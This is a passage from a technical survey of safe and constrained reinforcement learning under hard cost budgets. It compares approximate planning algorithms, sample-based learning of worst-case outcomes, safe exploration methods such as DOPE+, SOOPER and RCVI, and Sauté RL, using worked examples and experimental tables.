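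Suppose three parcels each use 3.4 of a budget of 10, and the rounding unit is 0.5. The method rounds each parcel down to 3, for a total of 9, and collects all three. The true total is 10.2, which exceeds the budget by 0.2 but is well below the guaranteed limit of $10+3\times0.5=11.5$.

To ensure that the true cost never exceeds $B$, McMahan and Zhu run the same method with a budget of $B-\varepsilon$, which leaves room for the rounding error. In the example, the reduced budget is 8.5, so the robot collects two parcels at a true cost of 6.8, which is the best it can do within 10 units. If the parcels needed 3.3 units each, all three would fit at 9.9, but the method would still count them as 9, which is over 8.5, and the robot would collect only two.

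The reward is at least the best achievable with a budget of $B-\varepsilon$, which can be much lower than the best achievable with $B$. In the extreme case, all the reward comes from a single item that uses the entire budget $B$, so the reduced budget excludes it. The method may even report that no feasible policy exists when one does.

Both variants can also define $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the budget. Either way, efficient planning requires that the largest cost not be enormously larger than the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that without such a condition, the problem remains NP-hard even if a small overrun is allowed. In their example, other large costs almost exactly cancel one very large negative cost, leaving a total near the budget of 1, so an error that is tiny relative to the individual costs is large relative to the budget.

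### How fast the methods ran

McMahan and Zhu tested the methods on random knapsack problems, with each item's reward and cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In these tests, $\varepsilon$ was a fraction of the budget.

With 15 steps and a budget of 15, the exact method took around a minute, since it may record up to $2^{15}$ totals. In another set of tests, with up to 16 steps, the exact method took over a minute and a half and the rounded method took about a hundredth of a second. Both earned the same reward.

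The rounded method took 2 seconds with 100 steps and a budget of 100. McMahan and Zhu's main text gives $\varepsilon$ as 0.1 for this test, but their appendix gives 0.01. With $\varepsilon=1$, which lets runs use up to twice the budget, the longest time was 0.0008 seconds.

These times measure how quickly the methods process many different totals, not how well they handle a tight budget. With 100 items costing at most 1 each and a budget of 100, taking every item was always within the budget, and the same was true of 15 steps with a budget of 15. With $\varepsilon=1$, the rounding unit was $100/H$, which is at least 1 for every number of steps tested, so the method rounded practically every cost down to zero.

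Another test gives better evidence about reward. McMahan and Zhu used 10 to 50 steps, budgets of 0.1 and 10, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Taking every item would cost about 25 on average over 50 steps, so with a budget of 10 the policy must choose which items to take. The exact method was too slow to find the best possible reward for comparison. However, the rounded method earns at least that reward and the reduced-budget method earns at most that reward, so if the two are close, both must be near the best. They were close even in the worst of ten trials at each length.

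The tests support the claim that rounding loses little when many small items compete for the budget. They include no random outcomes, so they provide no evidence about tasks where the agent must hold back budget for a rare accident.

### Relaxing the reward instead

Planning with a lower budget keeps the agent within the true one, but doesn't guarantee that its reward will be close to the best possible within the true budget. McMahan's 2024 method provides that guarantee by swapping the roles of reward and cost. It looks for the lowest worst-case cost at which the agent can still earn a given expected reward.

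The planner adds a reward demand $v$ to the state. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a demand $v_{s'}$ to each possible next state. These demands may differ, provided that the immediate reward and the average of the later demands are enough:

$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ \ge\ v.$$

Among the choices that satisfy this condition, the planner selects the one with the smallest worst-case cost:

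$$C_t(s,v)=\min_{a,\,(v_{s'})}\Big(c(s,a)+\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}C_{t+1}(s',v_{s'})\Big).$$

At the end of the run, the cost is zero if the remaining demand is at most zero, and infinite otherwise. The best reward within the budget is the largest $v$ for which $C_0(s_0,v)\le B$.

Suppose a zero-cost action takes a robot to one of two sites with equal probability. At either site, the robot can work to earn a reward of 10, at a cost of 2 at the easy site and 6 at the hard one, or earn nothing at no cost. To meet a demand of 5 in expected reward, it assigns a demand of 10 to the easy site and 0 to the hard one, so its worst-case cost is 2. To meet a demand of 10, it has to work at both sites, so its worst-case cost is 6. With a budget of 5, the robot's best expected reward is therefore 5.

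Assigning the demands is as hard as the knapsack problem, because a task with many possible next states has an enormous number of combinations. McMahan's algorithm considers the next states one at a time and rounds the running total of promised reward after each one. It also rounds the demands from step to step. These rounding errors only reduce reward, because the algorithm still calculates the worst-case cost of each choice without rounding.

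Every run therefore stays within the true budget, and the expected reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best. The running time is at most proportional to $H^7S^5A\,r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3$, where $r_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The bound is polynomial if rewards are not too large, but doubling the number of steps $H$ multiplies it by 128. The method handles only one budget, since finding any feasible policy for two budgets is NP-hard.

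### Allotting budgets to the next states

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, returns to relaxing the budget, but covers more kinds of constraint. The agent now assigns a budget $b_{s'}$ to each possible next state, instead of a reward demand. The condition depends on the constraint:

$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b\quad\text{(average cost)},\qquad c(s,a)+\max_{s'}b_{s'}\le b\quad\text{(hard budget)}.$$

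The maximum covers only next states that can occur. Under an average limit, the agent can give one next state a larger budget by giving another a smaller one, so what it may do after one outcome depends on what it would have done after another. Using the maximum avoids this dependence.

Under a hard budget there is no such trade, because the agent loses nothing by giving every possible next state the full remaining budget, $b-c(s,a)$. The allotments therefore bring no advantage when there is a single hard budget, and the running-time bound, proportional to $H^7S^6A$ for fixed costs and $\varepsilon$, is worse than McMahan and Zhu's.

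The advantage of McMahan's algorithm is that it can combine different types of constraint. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a vehicle with an anytime constraint on fuel, an average limit on carbon dioxide and a chance constraint on wear. The algorithm finds a policy whose reward is at least the best possible within the constraints, but the policy may exceed each constraint by up to $\varepsilon$. For a chance constraint, this slack applies to both the budget and the allowed probability of exceeding it.

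The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of constraints, but that number appears in the exponent. If the number of constraints can grow with the size of the task, McMahan proves that even finding a policy with small overruns is NP-hard.

The methods compare as follows, with $\varepsilon$ as an absolute amount:

| Method | Expected reward | Highest cost of any run | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
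| McMahan and Zhu, exact | The best within $B$ | $B$ | One or more hard budgets |
| McMahan and Zhu, rounded | At least the best within $B$ | $B+\varepsilon$ | One or more hard budgets |
| McMahan and Zhu, reduced budget | At least the best within $B-\varepsilon$ | $B$ | One or more hard budgets |
| McMahan, 2024 | At most $\varepsilon$ below the best within $B$ | $B$ | One |
| McMahan, 2025 | At least the best within $B$ | $B+\varepsilon$ | Several, of different kinds |

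If the budget is a physical limit, such as the capacity of a tank, only the exact method, the reduced budget and the 2024 method keep every run within it. If the designer has already built a safety margin into the budget, a small overrun may not matter, and the rounded method is simpler and has a better running-time bound.

### Planning with refuelling

Researchers in formal verification, which aims to prove that systems behave as specified, have studied a related problem for vehicles that refuel and keep running indefinitely. When a vehicle gains a fixed amount of energy at each refuelling stop, even deciding whether it can always avoid running out is at least as hard as solving mean-payoff games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known when Blahoudek and colleagues wrote in 2020.

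The consumption Markov decision process, a model with charging stations, avoids the difficulty because every stop fills the battery, so energy used before the stop no longer matters. For each state, the algorithm computes how much energy the vehicle needs to be sure of reaching a station. It then discards any station from which a vehicle with a full battery cannot be sure of reaching another station or returning to the same one. Discarding one station can make others fail this test, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until every remaining station passes. This takes at most one round per station, plus a final check.

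The goal is also simpler than maximising reward. The vehicle must never run out of energy, and with probability one it must visit a set of target states again and again. To reach a target, it may take an action that succeeds only sometimes, as long as it has enough energy to survive every other outcome. If the attempt fails, it recharges and tries again. The planner therefore assumes the worst case when it checks the energy supply, but relies on the probabilities of the outcomes for eventual success, because in the worst case every attempt could fail.

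Blahoudek and colleagues prove that their algorithm runs in polynomial time even when the capacity is a number with many digits. They tested it on an electric car in Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street, with three possible levels of energy use for each stretch of road. The model had 7,378 states. Adding the battery level to the state, as the exact method for hard budgets does with costs, would have produced 527,475 states at a capacity of 95. Their algorithm's running time levelled off above that capacity, while the time for the larger model kept growing. In a second test, based on a Mars rover and its helicopter, the algorithm solved a model with 160,000 states in under seven minutes.

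These results are consistent with the hardness of the knapsack problem because the algorithm does not maximise reward. Blahoudek and colleagues leave goals such as minimising average consumption to future work.

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2016) studies the guaranteed payoff optimisation problem, which is to find the highest expected reward among policies that guarantee a discounted total reward of at least $t$ on every possible run. The guarantee applies to reward, but if cost is defined as the negative of reward, it becomes a hard budget of $-t$ on the total discounted cost.

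Their agent also has only partial information about its state. It may be unable to tell two states apart, so any action it chooses must be safe in both. For example, a robot at the fork that cannot see which branch is flooded needs an action that is safe in either case.

The later paper *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the guarantee so that the total reward has to reach the threshold only with a stated probability. The agent again maximises its expected reward among the policies that meet this condition.

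## Can the worst case be learned, and can the learner stay within budget meanwhile?

The worst-case recursion and the planning methods built on it use a model of the environment. An agent without one must discover the possible outcomes by trying actions, and some of those outcomes may be the accidents that the budget is meant to prevent.

### A list of outcomes is enough

Minimal budgets depend only on which outcomes are possible, so an agent can learn them by seeing every possible outcome of every action at least once, without measuring how often each one occurs.

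Castellano and colleagues work out how many samples this takes with a simulator. The learner can name any state and action, and the simulator returns a next state and a damage of 0 or 1, drawn with the true probabilities. The learner samples each state-action pair $N$ times, lists the outcomes it has seen and runs the recursion on that list. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$, the chance that a particular one never appears in $N$ samples is at most

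$$(1-\mu)^N\le e^{-\mu N}.$$

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are at most $2|S|^2|A|$ combinations of state, action, next state and damage. The chance that any possible outcome is missing from the list is therefore at most $2|S|^2|A|\,e^{-\mu N}$. To keep this below $\delta$, the learner needs

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

samples per pair, where the logarithm is natural.

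For 100 states, 4 actions, $\mu=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, the logarithm is $\log(8{,}000{,}000)\approx 15.9$. The learner needs about 1,590 samples per pair, or 636,000 for all 400 pairs. Changing one number at a time gives the following:

| Change | Samples per pair | Samples in all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,590 | 636,000 |
| $\delta$ = one in a million | 2,511 | 1.0 million |
| 1,000 states | 2,050 | 8.2 million |
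| $\mu=0.001$ | 15,900 | 6.4 million |
| $\mu$ = one in a million | 15.9 million | 6.4 billion |

Extra confidence is cheap because $\delta$ is inside the logarithm. Rare outcomes are expensive because the number of samples grows in proportion to $1/\mu$.

Castellano and colleagues compare this with learning a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples per pair, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this is a million samples per pair, compared with $1/\mu=100$ for the list of outcomes. The advantage disappears if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million. The agent also learns only which actions are safe from the list, and still has to estimate probabilities to choose among them by expected reward.

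The formula has a factor of 2 because damage can take two values. If a cost can take $m$ values, the factor becomes $m$. If costs vary continuously, the largest cost in a sample will almost always be slightly below the largest possible cost, so the learner has to know an upper limit or add a margin to the largest cost it has observed.

### What one missing outcome can do

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5 and tries the shortcut 100 times in a simulator. Each trial has a 0.01 probability of mud, so the robot sees none with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. In that case, it calculates a minimal budget of 1 for the shortcut instead of 9 and treats it as safe. The robot would need 459 trials to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing the mud.

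A learned minimal budget may be too low, because sampling can miss outcomes, but it is never too high, because sampling never adds an outcome that cannot occur. A missed outcome does no harm if the learner has observed another that is at least as bad, but the learner cannot check this.

A learned policy can therefore be guaranteed to stay within a hard budget only with confidence $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ bounds the probability that learning produces a policy that could ever overrun. If 100 teams each learned a policy with $\delta=0.01$, we would expect at most about one of those policies to be able to overrun. A chance constraint with the same $\delta$ would allow all 100 policies to overrun in 1 per cent of their runs.

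Even this confidence depends on $\mu$, which the learner has to know in advance. If the learner assumes $\mu=0.01$ but mud has a probability of one in a million, 1,590 samples will miss it 99.8 per cent of the time. $\mu$ therefore has to come from something other than the samples, such as the physics of the machine.

### Damage during learning

A learned policy may stay within its budget even if the agent exceeded that budget during training. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between training in a simulator before deployment and learning during deployment. In a simulator, only the final policy has to be safe, but an agent that learns in the real world needs every intermediate policy to be safe too.

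The sampling method above should be run in a simulator, because on a real robot, an accident with a probability of 0.01 would happen about 16 times in the 1,590 trials of a single action.

Castellano and colleagues, in their work on limited exposure, study how to reduce such damage when the learner starts with no knowledge. They begin with a simple case, where a learner chooses repeatedly among several machines and the goal is to keep only those that never cause damage. The learner discards a machine the first time that machine causes damage, so it never discards a damage-free one.

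They define exposure as the number of times that the learner uses an unsafe machine, whether or not damage occurs. A machine that causes damage with probability $p_a$ lasts $1/p_a$ uses on average before the learner discards it, so the expected exposure is at most

$$\sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}}\frac{1}{p_a}.$$

If three unsafe machines have damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, the expected exposure is at most $2+10+1{,}000=1{,}012$ uses, almost all from the machine that rarely fails. The total damage is at most three units, one per machine.

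Tolerating a small probability of damage makes bad machines slower to detect. If the designer accepts machines with a damage probability of up to 0.1, a single failure no longer proves that a machine is unacceptable. Castellano and colleagues instead use a statistical test that compares two damage probabilities after each use. If the test must detect machines above 0.1 and may reject at most 5 per cent of those at or below 0.08, their bound on the average number of uses needed to detect a bad machine is about 1,180. With zero tolerance, the learner discards a machine with a damage probability of 0.1 after ten uses on average.

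In a task with several states, an action may be unsafe because it leads to damage later. The learner starts by presuming every state-action pair safe. It repeatedly picks one of these pairs at random and samples an outcome. If the outcome is damage, or a state where the learner has already marked every action unsafe, it marks the pair unsafe as well. The expected number of samples until it has found all unsafe pairs is at most

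$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1),$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability and $L$ is the lag, the longest delay before the damage from an unsafe action can show. The same number bounds the expected exposure.

With 100 states, 4 actions and $\rho=0.01$, the bound on exposure is about 240,000 if damage shows at once and 1.4 million if the lag is five steps. Castellano and colleagues call their bound "admittedly loose". The damage itself is at most 400 units, because the learner never retries a state-action pair that has caused damage, but 400 crashes would still be too many for most real robots.

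These figures are for a budget of zero. For a larger budget, the learner can use the same procedure by adding the remaining budget to the state, and "damage" then means exceeding the budget.

Castellano and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle. The robot spent two million episodes learning which actions could lead to a collision, then learned to reach a goal using only the actions it had not ruled out. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while a robot trained by ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 49 of 100 after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the first two million episodes, so it shows that knowing the unsafe actions helps, but not that the method needs less experience overall.

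### Why the learner has to know something

Castellano and colleagues describe unsafe events during this kind of training as "unavoidable". For example, a robot might face two identical doors, one of which leads to damage. Whatever rule it uses for its first choice, it picks one of the doors with probability at least one half, and that may be the wrong door. So without data, no learning method can guarantee a chance of damage below one half, even though a perfectly safe policy exists.

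A positive budget can leave room for experiments, but only if there is a known limit on the damage an experiment can do. In the left-right task, suppose it is known that no action causes more than one unit of damage and that going right ends the run safely. With a budget of 5, the agent can try going left whenever at least one unit remains and go right otherwise, so no run exceeds the budget even while it learns. Without the limit on damage per action, its first move left could cause 6 units of damage.

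Engineers can sometimes supply such limits for a whole machine, for example by bounding the disturbances that can push it off course. Castellano and colleagues point out that control methods based on such bounds can guarantee safety with probability one. These methods tend to perform poorly when the bounds are wide, because the controller must prepare for every disturbance within them.

### Starting from a safe policy

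Another form of prior knowledge is a policy that is already safe but earns little reward. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the learner such a policy and its expected cost $C_b$, which must be strictly below the budget $B$. The paper's algorithm, DOPE+, guarantees with high probability that every policy it uses during learning has an expected cost of at most $B$.

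Papers call this "zero hard constraint violation", but the constraint is still on expected cost. Suppose the budget is 25 and the learner uses one policy with an expected cost of 30, then another with an expected cost of 20. The cumulative violation is zero because the second policy's savings cancel the first policy's excess, while the hard violation is 5 because it counts only the excess. DOPE+ keeps the hard violation at zero, so it would never use the first policy, though single runs of the policies it does use may still exceed the budget.

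DOPE+ overestimates costs to stay safe while it is still uncertain. To the average cost observed for each state, action and step, it adds one margin for uncertainty about the cost and another for uncertainty about the transitions. It then looks for a policy whose expected cost, including these margins, is within the budget. The margins are large at first, and the learner can safely run the baseline while it collects data.

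The total reward lost over $K$ runs, compared with always using the best policy, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^{2.5}\,|S|\sqrt{|A|K}}{B-C_b},$$

up to logarithms. The average loss per run therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. The baseline's unused budget matters a great deal. With $B=25$, the bound is twenty times larger for a baseline with an expected cost of 24 than for one with an expected cost of 5. DOPE+ improved on its predecessor, DOPE, whose bound had $H^3$ in place of $H^{2.5}$.

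DOPE+ handles finite sets of states and actions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, extend the approach to continuous control with a method called SOOPER. It starts from a cautious policy, trained on recorded data or in an imperfect simulator, and switches back to it whenever exploration becomes too risky. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be a deliberately high estimate of the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the cautious policy. The agent may take a new action only if

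$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)<B.$$

Without discounting, an agent that has used 10 of its budget of 25 may take an action with an estimated later cost of 12, because the total is 22. If the estimate is 16, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over.

Wendl and colleagues train the exploring policy in a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still earn. This encourages the agent to find better routes that don't trigger the switch. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting poorly understood parts of the environment, which improves the model. As the model improves, $\bar Q$ falls and the agent can take more actions.

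They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The proof requires a policy that is safe under every model the learner initially considers plausible. The dynamics must also be smooth, with known limits on how sharply they change, and the disturbances must be Gaussian.

SOOPER tracks the cost of the current run, but the agent can still exceed the budget because $\bar Q$ estimates average future cost. The same rule would enforce a hard budget if it replaced $\bar Q$ with the largest possible undiscounted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and allowed the action only if the total was at most $B$. Enough budget would then remain after every possible outcome to finish with the cautious policy. But Gaussian disturbances are unbounded, so the largest possible cost could include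 the cost of almost any accident. A useful hard budget would require a known bound on the disturbances.

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy under slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. SOOPER satisfied the average constraint throughout learning in all five. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward, and the measured constraint held throughout. The car experiment is good evidence that learning on hardware can respect an average limit. The simulated results use averages over batches of 128 runs, so they provide little information about the worst single run.

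### Worst case over models or over outcomes

Wendl and colleagues plan for the worst model that fits their data, but they still average over the outcomes within that model. Robust constrained reinforcement learning makes the same choice for the final policy. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of models that might be true, the constraint is

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}(C)\le B.$$

Suppose the robot estimates the probability of mud on the shortcut at 0.01 but allows for a probability as high as 0.06. The expected cost of the shortcut is 1.08 under the estimate and $1+0.06\times 8=1.48$ under the worst model. With a budget of 5, the robot may therefore take the shortcut under the robust constraint, but a hard budget of 5 forbids it because the worst outcome costs 9.

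Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, show how the two kinds of worst case are related. Their limit is a minimum on a useful quantity, but the same argument applies to a maximum on cost. If the agent must satisfy the robust constraint at the start of the run and again after every possible sequence of steps, it must satisfy the limit in every run. This is because at the end of a run there is nothing left to average, so the expected total is the actual total. For example, after landing in the mud, the robot has incurred a cost of 1 and must incur another 8, and averaging over drier runs can't lower that total.

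Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm, RCVI, limits the expected cost and includes the remaining budget in the state. It collects samples from a simulator, estimates a central model and considers every model within a given distance of it. With confidence $1-\delta$, the final policy's expected cost under the worst model exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Its reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the best policy that meets the limit in every run, if such a policy exists. RCVI uses on the order of $|S||A|H^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples, with further factors for some measures of distance.

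They chose not to enforce the limit in every run partly because that would require a reliable list of possible outcomes, and an estimated list "can miss a rare successor". They show that if the true list is known, restricting the agent to safe actions prevents all violations under every model in the set.

The choice of distance between models also affects whether a hard budget can be met. Some measures, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, allow only outcomes that can occur in the central model. Total variation distance also allows probability to move to states that the central model never reaches, so a hard budget has to cover a jump to any state at any step, which may leave no feasible policy.

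Robustness also changes what the agent has to remember. With a single known model, an agent with an average constraint can ignore its past costs. Ganguly and Ghosh give an example where this is no longer true once the model is uncertain. Chance first gives the agent one unit of either reward or useful output, and the agent then chooses one more unit of either. It must obtain at least one unit of output on average. An agent that remembers what it received can choose the other and finish every run with one unit of each. Suppose the probability of receiving reward first may lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. An agent without memory must choose output with probability at least 0.55 to be safe under the worst model for output. Under the worst model for reward, it then earns at most $0.45+0.45=0.9$ on average.

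In Ganguly and Ghosh's experiments, only RCVI consistently satisfied the constraint during training. They deliberately chose strict limits that policies might be unable to meet without taking the remaining budget into account. In one of the two environments, RCVI earned less reward than most competing methods. The results support giving the policy the remaining budget when the limit is tight, but do not show how often this matters in practice.

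The guarantees differ in both what they limit and when they apply:

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Castellano and colleagues, list of outcomes | Simulator and smallest probability $\mu$ | With confidence $1-\delta$, no run of the final policy exceeds the budget |
| Castellano and colleagues, limited exposure | Nothing, if some damage is acceptable | The expected number of unsafe actions tried is finite |
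| Yu and colleagues, DOPE+ | Safe baseline and its expected cost | With high probability, every policy used in learning has an expected cost within the budget |
| Wendl and colleagues, SOOPER | Cautious policy and limits on the dynamics | With probability $1-\delta$, expected discounted cost is within the budget in every episode |
| Ganguly and Ghosh, RCVI | Simulator and size of the model set | With confidence $1-\delta$, the final policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ under every model in the set |

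### Safer policies see fewer accidents

Learning what is dangerous requires examples of danger, and a policy produces fewer of them as it becomes safer. Yang and colleagues call this the safety paradox. They study constraints that must hold at every step, which is equivalent to a budget of zero violations. Their agent estimates

$$F^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(\gamma^{N}\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to the first violation. This quantity is zero if no violation can occur and rises towards 1 as a violation becomes more imminent.

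They prove an upper limit on the relative error of an estimate of $F^\pi(s)$ from $K$ sampled runs, and this limit rises with the variance of $N$. Under further assumptions, they show that a safer policy has a higher variance, because the agent wanders for longer before it violates the constraint.

Their example is a random walk that moves one step towards danger with probability $p$ and one step away otherwise. From ten steps away, it reaches danger after an average of $10/(2p-1)$ steps. The variance is $10\times 4p(1-p)/(2p-1)^3$. (Yang and colleagues' formula has the square of the distance in place of the distance itself, which overstates the variance but does not change its direction.) With $\gamma=0.97$ and 100 sampled runs, a reckless policy and a safer one compare as follows:

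| | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to violation | 12.5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 35 |
| Yang and colleagues' limit on the relative error | 1.8% | 521% |
| Typical relative error, calculated directly | 0.8% | 6% |

The estimate gets worse as the policy becomes safer, but its error grows far less than the upper limit does. A rising upper limit doesn't by itself prove that the error rises. The theorem also applies only to states from which the policy is certain to violate the constraint eventually, so it doesn't cover policies that are almost perfectly safe.

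As a remedy, Yang and colleagues train a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the main one. When more than 95 per cent of recent samples look safe, the second policy collects half the data. The algorithm then reweights the data to correct for the difference between the two policies. Because the method deliberately causes accidents, they intend it only for simulators.

They tested the method on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1 per cent of the stored samples in nearly all tasks. With it, the share was about ten times higher in most, and the estimates of danger were more accurate in the four tasks where they measured this. On PointGoal, the average number of violating steps per run fell from 0.61 to 0.09, and the reward fell slightly, from 26.4 to 25.8. On PointPush, violations fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but results varied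 so much between the five training attempts that the difference may be due to chance.

An average of 0.09 violating steps means that at most 9 per cent of runs had any violation and the worst tenth averaged at most 0.9. Tetteh and Fleming measured far higher costs on the same kind of task, with more than 100 for the worst tenth of runs. The second policy cannot explain most of this gap, because Yang and colleagues' SAC-Lagrangian policies also averaged 0.09, compared with 48 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests. Yang and colleagues trained with a cost limit of zero instead of 25, and other differences in the set-up may have contributed.

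The paradox is less of a problem for a learner that keeps a list of outcomes. Once the mud is on the list, it stays there, however rarely the robot returns. A neural network that keeps learning from recent experience has no such permanent record. But neither kind of learner can discover an accident while avoiding the places where it could happen.

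## What do neural-network methods that track the budget guarantee?

Listing every state, action and outcome works only for small tasks. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to list, so researchers train neural networks that receive the remaining budget as an input. Some of these methods come with a proof that a hard budget holds with probability one, but the proofs apply to exact solutions, which a trained network only approximates.

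### Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues call their method Sauté RL, from "safety augmented". It changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone. A wrapper around the simulator adds the remaining budget $z$ to the state. If $l_t$ is the cost that counts against the budget at step $t$, the update is

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-l_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=B.$$

The agent's goal is to minimise a separate task cost $c$, which plays the part of negative reward. Once the budget is overspent, the wrapper replaces this task cost with a penalty $n$:

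$$\tilde c_n(s_t,z_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}c(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ n & \text{if } z_t<0.\end{cases}$$

Since $l_t$ is never negative, $z$ stays negative once it falls below zero, and the agent incurs the penalty $n$ at every later step. Any standard algorithm can train on the wrapped environment as if there were no constraint. Sootla and colleagues did this with five algorithms, including PPO, TRPO and SAC.

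If $n$ is infinite, the ordinary Bellman equation rules out every possible overrun, however improbable. Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this problem is also optimal under the hard budget, provided its expected cost is finite. If every policy has some chance of an overrun, they all have infinite expected cost, and the equation can't identify the least dangerous one.

### A finite penalty puts a price on overruns

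A network cannot train on infinite numbers, so in practice $n$ is finite. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 if it arrives by the shortcut and 8 by the long road. The shortcut has a 0.01 probability of ending in mud, which means an overrun, no reward and a penalty of $n$. Taking the shortcut is worth

$$0.99\times 10-0.01\,n=9.9-0.01\,n,$$

which is more than 8 whenever $n$ is below 190. With a penalty of 100, the robot takes the shortcut and overruns in one run out of a hundred. In general, an overrun is worth risking if its probability times the penalty is less than the reward gained by taking the risk. If mud had a probability of one in a million, the penalty would have to be almost two million.

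If a task has finitely many states, actions and steps, and a safe policy exists, then some finite penalty $n$ is large enough. This is because there are finitely many deterministic policies to compare, and each unsafe one has a nonzero probability of overrunning the budget. But to choose $n$, the designer has to know roughly how small that probability can be, and it may be tiny because an overrun can require a series of unlikely steps. With continuous disturbances, there may be no smallest probability, and then no finite penalty is certain to be enough.

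A finite penalty does still limit how often overruns happen. Suppose that task costs are never negative, that nothing is discounted, and that the best policy within the hard budget has an expected task cost of $V$. This policy is also available in the penalised problem, so the best policy there costs at most $V$. Every overrun adds at least $n$ to the cost, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{overrun})\le\frac{V}{n}.$$

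With $V=50$ and $n=10{,}000$, at most 0.5 per cent of runs exceed the budget. An exact solution with a finite penalty therefore satisfies a chance constraint. (In a run with a last step, the designer must also charge the penalty for an overrun caused by the final action, which the formula for $\tilde c_n$ would otherwise miss.)

This suggests making $n$ as large as possible, but very large penalties disrupt training. Sootla and colleagues tried six values on their double-pendulum task, with a budget of 40:

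| Penalty $n$ | Mean reward | Mean cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Reward peaked at a penalty of $n=1,000$. Costs hardly changed with $n$, and at least 95 per cent of runs stayed within the budget even at $n=0$, where an agent that exceeds the budget only stops receiving reward. The table omits the 5 per cent of runs with the highest costs, which would include any overruns. Sootla and colleagues saw fewer outlying costs as $n$ rose from 0 to 100, but more again at 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, because these penalties are far larger than the ordinary task costs, which are at most about 1 per step.

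### Other gaps between the theorem and the network

Even a perfectly chosen penalty would leave several sources of error.

The value of a state can drop abruptly where the remaining budget becomes too small. A network trained on samples tends to smooth out such drops, so it may rate an unsafe action as safe near them. Training also makes a limited number of small adjustments and is not guaranteed to reach the best policy the network could represent.

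Rare outcomes cause a different problem. The penalty affects the network only through overruns that occur in training, so if the robot never lands in the mud during training, the network learns the same thing whether $n$ is 200 or 200 million.

The agent also has to exceed the budget to learn from the penalty. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté RL does not address violations during training.

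### What the experiments found

Sootla and colleagues trained five policies per algorithm on the simpler pendulum task, with a budget of 30, and tested each policy in 100 runs. No run with the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO or SAC exceeded the budget. They describe these policies as safe with probability one, which a test of this size cannot establish.

They also compared several methods based on TRPO on an arm-reaching task with a budget of 10, and on a navigation task, Point Goal, with a budget of 20. These costs come from runs recorded during training:

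| Method | Reaching: return | Mean cost | 99th percentile | Point Goal: return | Mean cost | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −60.9 | 18.2 | 19.4 | 2.89 | 16.2 | 55.1 |
| CPO | −60.9 | 10.0 | 13.2 | 2.93 | 17.9 | 58.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −61.2 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 2.96 | 19.2 | 55.1 |
| CVaR limit, worst hundredth | −60.9 | 7.8 | 17.4 | 2.90 | 0.9 | 33.0 |
| Sauté TRPO | −61.4 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

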